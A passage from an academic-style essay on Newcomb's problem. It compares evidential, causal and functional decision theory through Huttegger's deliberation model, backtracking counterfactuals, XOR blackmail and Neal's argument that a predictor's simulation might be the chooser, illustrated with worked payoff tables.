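Suppose, for illustration, that the gap starts at 0.8 and halves in every round:

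| Rounds completed | P(million) if she one-boxes | P(million) if she two-boxes | EDT's advantage for one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 0.1000 | $799,000 |
| 3 | 0.5500 | 0.4500 | $99,000 |
| 6 | 0.5063 | 0.4938 | $11,500 |
| 9 | 0.5008 | 0.4992 | $563 |
| 10 | 0.5004 | 0.4996 | −$219 |

At first she becomes more and more confident that she will take one box. After the tenth round that confidence starts to fall, and from then on every calculation favours taking both boxes. She ends up certain that she will two-box, as CDT recommends. The exact figures don't matter, as long as the gap keeps closing and nothing else influences the process.

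Skyrms's chooser stops deliberating when the two options are worth the same. Huttegger sees no good reason for her to stop there, since her choice and the prediction are still correlated and she might learn something relevant by thinking more. Even if she did stop, any further weakening of the correlation would make her favor taking both boxes.

As in the tickle defence, the gap closes because she can't learn anything new about the forecast from her choice if it comes entirely from beliefs, desires and a decision rule that she knows. Unlike Eells, Huttegger doesn't need to assume that the correlation has a common cause.

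The model determines what she will do but not what she will believe about the million. She ends at 0.5 in the table only because the two probabilities started at 0.9 and 0.1 and moved by equal amounts. Huttegger also describes a version in which she becomes sure that the box is empty whatever she does.

R doesn't stay at 0.9 for her in either version. If she ends at 0.5, she thinks that in her own case the predictor did no better than a coin toss. If she is sure that the box is empty, she thinks the forecast is right if she two-boxes and wrong if she one-boxes. Neal's condition excludes this sort of change. So Huttegger's model describes someone who stops satisfying the condition by deliberating, and it doesn't show that someone who satisfies the condition should two-box under EDT.

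### What the model assumes

The tickle defence requires the woman to have access to her own beliefs and desires. Lewis thought this requirement made the defence much less interesting. He granted that a fully rational person could never face a Newcomb problem, if being fully rational includes self-knowledge. But he wanted decision theory to advise partly rational people too, and they may be unable to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are.

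Huttegger answers that he is comparing the best versions of two theories, and that whether people can follow them is a separate question. CDT is also demanding, since it requires people to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He also cites Stalnaker's point that having access to one's beliefs doesn't require being able to put them into words, and if beliefs can be unconscious, then beliefs about them can be too.

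A harder assumption to defend is that her beliefs, desires and decision rule include everything about her that bears on the forecast. This fails if the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions, and Huttegger accepts that she could reasonably believe the predictor does. He says that someone who believes this doesn't expect to act with "integrity", by which he means choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts. He thinks decision theory is best suited to people who do expect to act with integrity. For people who don't, EDT may still recommend one-boxing.

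He notes that the gap doesn't have to close completely for her to two-box. With these prizes, though, it has to fall from 0.8 to below 0.001. A predictor that had studied her brain, or thousands of people like her, would need only a tiny advantage over her self-knowledge to keep the gap wider than that. The standard story comes close to stipulating such an advantage, since it describes a predictor that is very good at predicting choices and a chooser who has just encountered the problem.

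### Khan's reply

Khan accepts Huttegger's result for Newcomb's problem but argues that it doesn't extend to Death in Damascus. In Khan's example, fleeing costs Tereza 1, so she gets 9 if she flees and lives, and −1 if she flees and dies. Let a be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and b the probability that he is there if she flees. Under EDT

V(stay) = 10a

V(flee) = 9(1 − b) − b = 9 − 10b

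and the two are equal when a + b = 0.9.

In Newcomb's problem, the options are equally good when the difference between the two conditional probabilities is 0.001. Deliberation in Huttegger's model shrinks that difference, so two-boxing eventually becomes better for the woman. Tereza's choice depends on the sum of the two probabilities, which can stay the same as the difference shrinks. Khan thinks it most plausible that both probabilities would move equally towards their average, which would leave the sum unchanged.

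If Death's accuracy is 0.9, Tereza starts with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Their sum is 1, so staying is better throughout and she becomes certain that she will stay. This outcome depends entirely on her starting values. If she had started with a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, the sum would have been 0.8 and she would have become certain that she would flee.

Under CDT, the two options have equal expected utility when the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45. With an accuracy of 0.9, this happens when her probability of fleeing is 0.4375. (Khan gives 0.474 for an accuracy of 0.99, but the payoffs in the example imply 0.449.) Huttegger's model reaches that balance only if she starts at exactly the right point, or if her choice changes and the gap closes at exactly the right relative speeds, which Khan reasonably calls forced.

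Huttegger's result for the boxes still holds for choosers who meet his assumptions, but he hasn't shown that EDT and CDT agree in general once people deliberate.

### Whether a deliberator can predict her own choice

All these models give the chooser a probability for her own act while she is still deciding whether to do it. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that she can have one. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction, and in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* he says that decision theory should disallow such probabilities.

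Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, critically examines two of their arguments. One depends on the idea that the bets a person would accept reveal her probabilities. Suppose a friend offers the woman a ticket that pays $100 if she takes both boxes. If she means to take both, she should buy it whether it costs $60 or $95, because she can make sure it pays. And a free ticket that pays $5,000 if she takes only one box might change her choice. Her willingness to bet depends on what she stands to gain, so it doesn't reveal how likely she thinks either act is.

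The other argument is that these probabilities would be useless, since she can't choose an act on the grounds that she will probably do it. Joyce agrees that "I'll probably do this, so I should" is bad reasoning, but he doesn't think people need to give up the probabilities to avoid it. In a passage that the blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes, he points out that neither CDT nor EDT uses an act's probability to calculate the act's value.

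In Death in Damascus, Tereza's probability of staying does affect CDT's advice, but only because it is evidence of where Death will be. This effect also works against the fallacy, because the more likely she is to stay, the more reason she has to flee.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, replies to many of the arguments for Levi's thesis, including the betting argument, and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own options. Vavova, responding to Hájek, instead describes the thesis as the claim that a deliberator can't rationally take into account evidence about what she is likely to do. That seems closer to what troubles people about p. The woman could have a probability of 0.2 for one-boxing and still be wrong to treat it as a fact she must accept, like the weather. Liu and Price (2018) say in *Deliberation and Prediction* that much of the disagreement is about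 terminology or about which model of deliberation people have in mind.

Huttegger discusses a stronger claim by Frank Ramsey, that the choice a person is making can be a sign of the past for other people, or for herself later, but not for her as she chooses. If Ramsey was right, the woman's probability of the million shouldn't change with p at all, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Huttegger himself expects this independence only in people who act with integrity.

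In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that a deliberator's beliefs about her own acts are closely tied to the immediate causes of those acts. By making up her mind, she can create evidence about what she will do that outweighs any earlier correlation. Joyce still regards Newcomb problems as real decisions and as counterexamples to evidential decision theory (EDT).

If Levi and Spohn are right, a friend who watches the woman wavering can put the probability of the million at 0.26, but the woman herself can't by this method. This makes little difference to her choice, because to use EDT she needs only the probability of the million given each option, and the dominance argument uses no probabilities. Tereza would have more trouble, because she can't use CDT to choose until she has some view of where Death will be.

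If Joyce and Hájek are right, the woman can use the 0.26 too. She could sensibly rely on it if she had to decide, before choosing, whether to put down a deposit on a house. But the figure depends on which way she is leaning now. If she changes her mind and takes one box, it will rise to 0.9, even though nobody has touched the money.

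## When the predictor models the decision procedure itself

When the woman changes her mind and her probability of the million rises from 0.26 to 0.9, the change is in her belief about the box. Some one-boxers make the stronger claim that the forecast would have been different if she had chosen otherwise. Someone could agree that her choice is good evidence of the forecast and still deny the stronger claim.

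### If she had chosen otherwise

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The counterfactuals people use to make choices mostly run forward in time, as in "If I had left earlier, I would have caught the train." A backtracking counterfactual is a claim that the past would have been different if the present had been different. Someone who sees a neighbour at the bus stop might say, "If he were driving today, the garage would have finished with his car yesterday." That could well be true, even though his driving today would not have caused the garage to finish yesterday.

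Suppose the woman takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. If we keep the past as it was and change only her choice, she would have got nothing by taking one box. If we backtrack, letting the past differ to fit her new choice, the predictor would probably have foreseen that choice, and she would have got a million.

David Lewis set backtracking aside because he used counterfactuals to define causation. Roughly, one event causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. For example, a fall in air pressure makes a barometer drop and then brings a storm. With backtracking, we could say that if the barometer hadn't dropped, the pressure wouldn't have fallen, and so there would have been no storm. The barometer's drop would then count as a cause of the storm. Lewis also held that an imagined world is closer to the actual one the more of space and time they share.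 The closest world in which the woman chooses differently therefore has the same past, including the same forecast.

This is a good reason to keep backtracking out of a definition of causation, but it doesn't show that a chooser should ignore backtracking. The philosopher Terence Horgan defended one-boxing in 1981 by arguing that she should use backtracking when she decides. She is nearly certain that a very good predictor will be right whatever she does. If she holds the forecast fixed while comparing her options, she gives weight to outcomes she is almost sure won't happen, such as taking both boxes and finding the million. A two-boxer can answer that those outcomes show what her act contributes, which is what she needs to know. Horgan later described the dispute as a stalemate.

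Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, gives the disagreement a formal version. He starts with a set of possible worlds and a rule that picks out, for any world and any statement, the closest world where the statement is true. "If A were true, Q would be true", written A > Q, holds in a world when Q is true in the closest world where A is true. Let A₁ and A₂ stand for taking one box and taking both, and P₁ and P₂ for the matching forecasts. Someone who has taken one box, as the predictor expected, can then believe either of two things about the alternative:

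A₂ > P₂ (the forecast would have been different)

A₂ > P₁ (the forecast would have been the same, and wrong)

Fourny connects these to two ideas of free choice. With independent free choice, everything a choice can't causally influence would have been the same whatever the person chose. With contingent free choice, the forecast is correct in every possible world, and the person is free because she chooses otherwise in some possible world. He thinks one-boxers and two-boxers are equally rational but start from different assumptions.

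Neither idea quite fits the running example, where R is 0.9. Fourny's independent free choice also requires that the choice be uncorrelated with the forecast, which is false here. A two-boxer needs only the claim that the forecast would have been the same if the choice had been different. A predictor that is correct in every possible world can't be wrong one time in ten, so a one-boxer can claim only that a different choice would probably have meant a different forecast.

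The formal version also doesn't specify which worlds count as closest. To settle that, a one-boxer needs a fact about how the predictor works that explains why the forecast should vary with the choice.

### When the past settles the choice

Backtracking is harder to avoid in a deterministic universe, because if the laws of physics and the distant past together settle that the woman takes one box, she could have taken both only if the laws or the past had been different. Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga have used this to challenge CDT. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) presents their challenge as two bets, which the woman makes by raising her hand or keeping it down. She is confident in a deterministic theory of physics. In the first bet, raising her hand wins if the theory is true and keeping it down wins if the theory is false, so she should raise it. The second bet is a Newcomb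 problem. It pays a million if the universe began in a state that, by the theory's laws, leads to her raising her hand, plus $1,000 for keeping her hand down, however the universe began. CDT recommends keeping it down, since she can't influence how the universe began. But if she stays confident in the theory while supposing that she raises her hand, then under that supposition she should also be confident that the universe began in a state that pays the million. Elga proves that no single set of probabilities supports both raising her hand in the first bet and keeping it down in the second, provided that the extra prize is small enough and that she never supposes both that the theory is true and that she does something it rules out.

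Fusco answers that the chooser needn't use the same probabilities in both bets. The laws of physics work like a very accurate predictor here. As with Tereza in Damascus, the stakes can change how likely a chooser thinks she is to take each option, and so what she thinks the laws predict. She could begin both bets with the same probabilities and finish deliberating with different ones. If she faces both bets at once and has only one hand to raise or keep down, Fusco says, she has a third problem with its own payoffs, which isn't a Newcomb problem. Fusco's answer defends CDT against the charge of inconsistency, but it gives a one-boxer no reason to stop backtracking.

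### One function, worked out twice

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, proposed in 2010, and its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), give a reason why the forecast should vary with the choice. In both theories, a decision is the output of a function that a good predictor has already computed.

The forecast and the choice then match for the same reason that two working calculators both show 56 for 7 × 8. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish this subjunctive dependence from some other connections:

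- A scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator there displays. Her note depends on the display causally as well as subjunctively, and they treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.
- A calculator in Tokyo happens to be pink, like the one in Paris. This is only a coincidence, and the scribe's choice of a different colour would have made no difference in Tokyo.
- Humans and aliens, on different sides of the universe, discover arithmetic independently and build calculators. Their calculators give the same answers, although it would be odd to explain this by a common cause.

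A predictor that models the woman is like a second calculator. It has a description of how she turns beliefs and desires into a choice, and it works out what that procedure would produce when she faces the boxes. It might do this with a mental picture of her, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she has, in effect, a "twin" inside the predictor's mind.

A chooser who follows FDT then reasons like this:

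1. She treats her decision as the output of a function F, which takes her beliefs, her goals and what she has observed, and gives a choice.
2. She works out what in the world depends on that output. Her own act does, and so does the forecast. The $1,000 in the transparent box doesn't.
3. For each option, she imagines F giving that option as its output. She changes everything that depends on the output and leaves everything else alone.
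4. She compares the expected values and chooses the option with the highest.

Let W be the value of an option under FDT, and let do(F = one box) stand for the imagined change in step 3 when the option is one-boxing. With M for the million being there,

W(one box) = P(M | do(F = one box)) × 1,000,000

W(both boxes) = P(M | do(F = both boxes)) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

CDT has the same form, except that the chooser imagines changing her physical act and considers only the effects of that change, so the probability of the million is the same for both options. Under FDT, when R is 0.9, that probability is 0.9 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing. One-boxing therefore has an expected value of $900,000, and two-boxing has one of $101,000.

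EDT gives the same figures because the calculation assumes that all of the predictor's accuracy comes from its model of F. If some of the accuracy came from another source, the two theories would give different figures.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the dominance argument for the same reason. In that argument, two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast was, but they object that the calculation changes the woman's act without changing the output of her decision procedure. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. A two-boxer would reply that the woman should vary her act, since it is the only thing she can now cause.

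Someone who follows FDT may be almost certain that she will one-box, and therefore about 90 percent sure that the million is there. This confidence gives her no reason to take both boxes instead. To work out what she would get by taking both, she imagines F giving a different output, and in that imagined case the predictor has probably left the box empty.

### Where FDT and EDT disagree

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes the correlation between smoking and cancer, and no one has modelled the chooser's decision. Suppose, to match the running example, that 90 percent of people who abstain avoid cancer and 90 percent of people who smoke get it. Avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000 and smoking is worth $1,000. Without the tickle defence, EDT values abstaining at $900,000 and smoking at $101,000. Under FDT, the chance of avoiding cancer doesn't vary with the output of the chooser's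 procedure, so smoking is worth $1,000 more than abstaining.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, without the tickle defence | One box | Abstain |
| CDT | Both boxes | Smoke |
| FDT | One box | Smoke |

Yudkowsky had argued earlier that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion problem. A causal decision theorist would sign a binding contract to one-box if it took effect before the forecast, because it would make the million more likely. She would refuse a binding contract not to smoke, even if it took effect before any cancer spread, because it would do nothing for her health. So even a two-boxer should accept that a predictor differs from a lesion, though she can still say that the difference stops mattering once the predictor has made its forecast.

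A follower of FDT would smoke if the lesion were one that changes which decision rule people follow. That lesion helps determine which procedure someone has, but it doesn't depend on what the procedure recommends. For the same reason, she would take both boxes if the predictor had looked only for a gene that inclines people towards one-boxing.

Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the smoking lesion problem, which they call "badly confused". In their formal version, they have to assume that the chooser doesn't know whether she likes smoking. And if everyone followed evidential decision theory, nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion.

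They prefer a case called XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter only if either she has no termites and would pay, or she has termites and wouldn't pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

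She can be sure that she has termites if she refuses and that she doesn't if she pays, so EDT recommends paying. The tickle defence doesn't help, because this correlation holds even if she knows her own mind perfectly. Under FDT, her decision procedure affects whether she gets letters, but not whether she gets termites. If one house in a hundred has them, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, while people who would refuse lose $10,000, so FDT recommends refusing. CDT does too, but only because paying can't get rid of termites.

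### What her deliberation has to do with the forecast

If the predictor modelled the woman's decision procedure well, she is following that same procedure when she deliberates, and the predictor has already worked out what she will choose. It may have traced each argument she would consider or found a quicker way to the same answer. In that sense, the predictor assessed her deliberation before she began it.

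So if she keeps thinking and ends up choosing both boxes, a good predictor will probably have expected that and left the opaque box empty. But she can't protect the million merely by stopping early. If her procedure would respond to this worry by stopping early, a good model of it would have stopped early too, so her choice is still what matters.

None of this requires her thoughts to affect the past causally. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no physical signal passes from the act to the forecast, and that a chooser who follows FDT can accept modern physics.

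Some people nevertheless say that she can control the past. The best case for this is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a deterministic program, in separate rooms with identical inputs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the dilemma, two people who reason alike get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. That last outcome is impossible with exact copies, because whatever one writes on its notepad, the other writes too. One copy can therefore reliably get a message onto the other's notepad by writing it on its own. The same would be true if the other copy had run the day before.

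Suppose the woman could play practice rounds with toy money as often as she liked, and the forecast matched her choice every time, even when she changed her mind at the last second or chose by counting the letters in a sentence. She would probably come to feel that she was deciding what the box contained, and might find it odd to abandon that feeling when the money became real.

People who say she "controls" what is in the box mean that her free choice settles what was true all along. Her choice at one o'clock can't turn a box that was empty at noon into one that was full at noon. They add that in a deterministic universe nobody changes the future either. Others find it more natural to say that the past controls her, or that her choice and the contents merely match. All these descriptions fit the same events, so the choice of word matters less than whether she should take the match into account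 when choosing.

How far this kind of control extends is also in doubt. The case for it is strongest for exact copies and weakens as the copies differ. If slight similarities were enough, someone might try to be honest in the hope that her great-grandparents had been honest too, since relatives think somewhat alike. One could reject her reasoning because the correlation is tiny, or because trying to improve the past is a mistake however large the correlation is. Someone who one-boxes because she thinks she controls the forecast can consistently give only the first reason.

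### Choosing with the money in view

Most criticism of FDT concerns cases where the chooser can already see what the predictor did. In one, much like Gibbard and Harper's version, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if it expects the woman to leave the $1,000 behind if she sees both boxes full. She sees both full. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, but FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because the predictor assessed her procedure for this situation. With R at 0.9, and assuming she would take both if the second box were empty, leaving the $1,000 is worth $900,100 under FDT and taking it is worth $101,000.

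Yudkowsky and Soares accept an even harsher result. A blackmailer runs a program that will publish damaging secrets, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000 within a day. She runs it only against people she expects to pay, but she wrongly expects payment from 0.09 percent of those who would refuse. People who would refuse therefore lose $900 on average, while those who would pay lose $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing, even to a victim who already has the blackmail letter and knows that refusing will cost $1,000,000.

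In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects to functional decision theory (FDT) by appealing to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that a chooser who knows for certain what each option would get her should take the one that gets her most. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most important test of a decision theory is how much utility people achieve by following it. MacAskill likes the spirit of this test but finds it underspecified, and says FDT does "very poorly" on any precise version of it.

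In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz also thinks that taking both of the transparent boxes is rational, since this guarantees $1,000 more. He accepts that people who take only one usually end up richer. He describes the intuition behind FDT as the idea that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the person who has it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that followers of CDT and EDT would commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 if they could, so it should be rational to act as if they had. They add that a follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the million, though information shouldn't harm a rational person. People who follow FDT also nearly always find the box full, while the others nearly always find it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that such predictors reward irrationality, because the predictor responds only to the choice it expects,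 however the person reaches it. They call problems of this kind fair, but admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely.

These replies show that a disposition to leave the $1,000 would be good to have, which two-boxers already grant. They are less convincing about the act of refusing once the victim is holding the blackmail letter, because the average that favours refusing includes people who never received one. In the standard problem, the woman doesn't know what is in the opaque box, so she can imagine it empty or full without contradicting anything she has seen. With transparent boxes, she can see that the box is full, but she has to imagine that it would probably be empty if she took both. Someone could accept FDT's reasoning in the standard problem and reject it when the boxes are transparent.

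### Supposing that a function had a different output

If F gives "one box" in this situation, it does so as a matter of logic. Imagining that it gives "both boxes" is then like imagining that 7 × 8 is 54. This is a counterlogical supposition, and it isn't obvious what else should change with it. Perhaps 8 × 7 should be 54 as well, but it is harder to say whether 7 × 9 should drop to 61, or whether seven rows of eight chairs should have two fewer chairs. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the woman can't use logic alone to conclude that the forecast should change and the $1,000 should stay where it is.

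Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions. Their formal theory avoids the difficulty by giving the chooser a diagram of what depends on F's output. They say that working out such a diagram from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They accept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl has shown how to do this for causal diagrams.

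They do argue that the task is possible. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if it were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. The comparison is fair while the woman is undecided, because she doesn't know F's output. It helps less once she knows, for instance when she walks away with the million and wonders what she would have got by taking both.

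She can't avoid the impossibility by asking what would happen if she used a different procedure. That question is coherent, since she could have been a different sort of person, but the predictor modelled the procedure she actually has. For the forecast to change, she would again have to imagine something impossible, that the predictor modelled her actual procedure and got the output of a different one.

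Defenders of FDT sometimes reply that every decision theory has this difficulty. In a deterministic universe, the past and the laws allow only one choice, so a causal decision theorist who considers a different one is also imagining something that couldn't have happened. This is a reasonable point, but the difficulty is worse for FDT, because it has to consider inconsistent universes, such as one in which 7 × 8 is 54, rather than consistent ones with slightly different laws.

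### When two processes run the same function

FDT also needs a way to tell when two processes run the same function. If a function is just the choice made in front of these boxes, then everyone who takes both runs the same one, whether they thought about dominance for an hour or always take whatever is on offer. If it is the whole process by which a brain turns perception into behaviour, then no two people run the same one, and the predictor's model, which is wrong one time in ten, doesn't run the same function as the woman. FDT needs a definition between these two, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't say exactly what it is, only that an imperfect model weakens the connection between prediction and choice without removing it.

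Critics have illustrated the difficulty with a calculator from a foreign country that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, so it displays 7 × 8 as −56. It might be computing a different function, or the same function with the opposite convention for minus signs. Examining its circuits can't show which, because that depends on how people there read the display.

The foreign calculator seems to be a weaker objection than it first looks. However we describe it, we can work out its display from the ordinary calculator's, and if 7 × 8 were 54, it would show −54. Likewise, a predictor could write its forecasts in a code that swaps "one" and "both", and they would be just as closely tied to the choice. How much two minds must have in common is a harder question, because changing the notation doesn't answer it.

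Another objection is that a tiny difference in the predictor could reverse FDT's advice. In a series of predictors running from one that looks only at a birthmark to one that models the woman's reasoning in detail, the advice changes at some point from taking two boxes to taking one. Defenders reply that advice often switches like this, as when the price of a hotel room rises a cent at a time and at some point a traveller should go elsewhere.

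That reply works if the tie can vary in strength. Suppose the predictor models the woman's procedure with probability s and otherwise uses an outward sign that doesn't depend on her procedure, and that it is right 90 percent of the time either way. Under EDT, the advantage of one-boxing is $799,000 whatever s is, as long as she doesn't know what the sign shows. Under FDT, only the cases where the predictor models her procedure count, so the advantage in dollars is 800,000 × s − 1,000.

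| Chance that the predictor models her procedure (s) | FDT's advantage for one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 1 | $799,000 |
| 0.1 | $79,000 |
| 0.01 | $7,000 |
| 0.00125 | $0 |
| 0 | −$1,000 |

The expected advantage of one-boxing over two-boxing changes smoothly with the probability that the predictor modelled the agent, and the advice switches where that advantage crosses zero. One-boxing is the better choice once the probability exceeds 1 in 800. But if running the same function is all or nothing, the advantage doesn't change gradually, and the objection still applies.

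### A predictor that uses only statistics

Neal argues that people facing his group-based predictors, which don't model anyone's reasoning, should take both boxes. FDT might seem bound to agree, since nobody has worked out the woman's procedure in advance.

However, these predictors learn from people who have already chosen, and some of those people may reason as she does. In Neal's example with two groups, 110 of the 200 people in the smaller group would take one box and 90 would take both. Suppose the predictor has observed all 200 and forecasts the majority's choice, and the woman, a newcomer to the group, is about to take one box. Some of the 110 may share her procedure, but the 90 can't, because people who run the same function in the same situation make the same choice.

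If her procedure had given "both boxes", everyone in the sample who shares it would have taken both too. If 11 people share it, the count becomes 99 one-boxers to 101 two-boxers, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for the group. If only ten share it, the count is tied, and with fewer than ten, most of the group still take one box. So the prediction can depend on her procedure even if the predictor has no model of her, but only if enough people in the sample reason exactly as she does. She would find it very hard to know whether they do, because it is so unclear what counts as the same procedure.

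FDT can therefore agree with Neal about some statistical predictors and with EDT about others. If the woman doesn't know which kind she faces, the predictor's accuracy is a clue. With Neal's groups, a predictor can reach an accuracy of 0.770 without modelling anyone, so a similar accuracy is weak evidence that the predictor has modelled her reasoning. Neal thinks a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the thoughts of the people it predicts.

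## When the predictor simulates the deliberation

To forecast the woman's choice almost perfectly, a predictor might have to run a detailed simulation of her thinking about the boxes. If the simulation thinks just as she does, then for all she knows, she is the simulation. In that case the predictor hasn't yet filled the opaque box, and what it does next will depend on her choice.

Several people found this argument independently. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, says he had written a paper about it twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought of it in about 2002 and posted it on his blog as *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005). David Lewis came close to it in 1979, when he wrote that a good way to predict his choice would be to make a replica of him and watch what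 it did. Neal finds it strange that Lewis didn't ask whether he might be the replica.

### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. A nearly perfect predictor has to simulate the chooser's thoughts in detail.
2. The simulation is conscious, and its thoughts are just like hers.
3. She therefore can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulation.
4. The predictor fills the opaque box if the simulated chooser takes one box, and leaves it empty if the simulated chooser takes both.

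Neal uses "nearly perfect" to mean an accuracy of about 0.9999. Someone's choice might depend on whether an old memory comes back to her, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. A predictor that only sorted people into groups would miss such things. In Aaronson's example, a chooser remembers a counsellor at summer camp who scolded him for hiding candy bars. The chooser counts the letters in the names of the camp, the counsellor and the candy bar, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Aaronson calls predicting him "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it reliably could predict everything else about him too.

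The second premise relies on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its states work together and not on what it is made of. If functionalism is right, a computer that reproduced the workings of the woman's mind would be conscious too. She couldn't prove that she was real by pinching herself, because the simulated chooser would also pinch herself and feel it.

In Neal's version, the predictor scans the woman's brain and body in the examination room. It then simulates her deliberation faster than real life and prepares the boxes before she starts to think. (If its computer is too slow, he suggests slowing down time for her with a strong gravitational field.)

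### What CDT recommends

Suppose she knows that the predictor simulates each chooser once. This is how much the real chooser receives in each case:

| | She is real; the simulation took one box | She is real; the simulation took both | She is the simulation; the real chooser takes one box | She is the simulation; the real chooser takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
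| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is better if she is real, and one-boxing is better if she is the simulation. Neither dominates, so she needs probabilities. If x is her probability of being the simulation, then under CDT

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = x × 1,000,000 − (1 − x) × 1,000

Neal assumes that she is equally likely to be either, which gives

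0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing. It would do so for any x above 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

EDT also recommends one-boxing, by a margin of $999,000 × R, or about $998,900 if R is 0.9999. This is twice CDT's margin because EDT treats her choice as evidence that the other version of her chooses the same way, while CDT counts only what one version's choice causes.

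Less accurate predictors can also use simulations. Neal imagines a predictor who simulates people very accurately but has a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the simulation is perfect and the assistant makes a mistake one time in ten, R is 0.9, as in the running example. Choosing one box in the simulation then raises the probability of the million from 0.1 to 0.9, and the advantage of one-boxing under CDT is 0.5 × $800,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $399,500.

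Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a predictor that flips a coin. On tails it simulates the chooser, and on heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, so its accuracy is 0.75. The chooser might calculate the probability that she is the simulation in either of two ways. She might start with a 1/2 chance that a simulation takes place and split it equally between the real and simulated versions of her, which gives 1/4. Or she might treat the three positions she could be in (real after heads, real after tails, simulated after tails) as equally likely, which gives 1/3. Philosophers disagree about which method is right. Under CDT, the expected payoff from one-boxing exceeds that from two-boxing by $249,250 with the first method and by about $332,700 with the second.

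### Whether the simulated chooser would care

These calculations assume that the simulated chooser cares how much money the real one receives. She can't spend any of it herself, and the predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after she chooses. If a chooser wouldn't care about the real one if she were simulated, she should choose as if she were real. CDT then recommends taking two boxes and EDT one, as usual.

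Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither can be sure she isn't the real one. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who didn't care about a person very like herself would have no reason to care about her own future self. The comparison is imperfect, because the woman will become her future self but the simulation will never become the real chooser. *simulation aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong forum post, also assumes that the simulation cares about the real chooser, and says this assumption may be where the theory fails.

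But she doesn't have to care very much. If she has an even chance of being the simulation, CDT recommends one-boxing as long as she would, if simulated, value a dollar for the real chooser more than a tenth of a cent for herself. Neal also points out that she might be planning to give the money to charity, in which case it hardly matters which of them she is.

### Deliberation as an ordinary cause

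If the woman is the simulation, her deliberation helps to cause the forecast without influencing the past, because she chooses first and the predictor then acts on her choice. In Burgess's terms, she is still in the first stage, before the predictor has all its information, even though it feels to her like the second. If she is real, the forecast has already been made, and her deliberation affects only which boxes she takes.

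So if she keeps thinking and ends up choosing both boxes, her thinking may be why the opaque box is empty. Stopping early would help only if it changed her choice.

FDT also recommends one-boxing here, but its reason is that her decision settles both her act and the forecast. In the simulation argument, as Cooper and colleagues point out, she can influence her act or the forecast, but never both. She can think of the simulation as a second person who might choose differently, and she doesn't have to imagine a function giving an output other than the one it actually gives.

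The argument can even apply to transparent boxes, if the predictor tests the chooser by simulating her seeing two full boxes. The million she sees might then be simulated. She can't be certain what each option would get her, so MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't determine which one she should choose.

Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would want the chooser to take both. Neal replies that if the chooser is the simulation, the friend may not be there, and that a friend who was there and understood the situation would advise her to take only one. The second claim seems right only if the friend might be simulated too, because a friend who knew he was looking at real boxes would still tell her to take both.

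### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor that couldn't measure the woman's brain exactly might include some randomness in its simulations, run several of them and go by the majority. Neal works out a case with three. The real chooser and the three simulated ones all choose at random, each taking one box with probability p. (This predictor doesn't follow Nozick's rule of leaving the box empty for people who choose at random.) The probability that at least two of the three simulated choosers take one box is

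q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real chooser can expect to receive

1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p)

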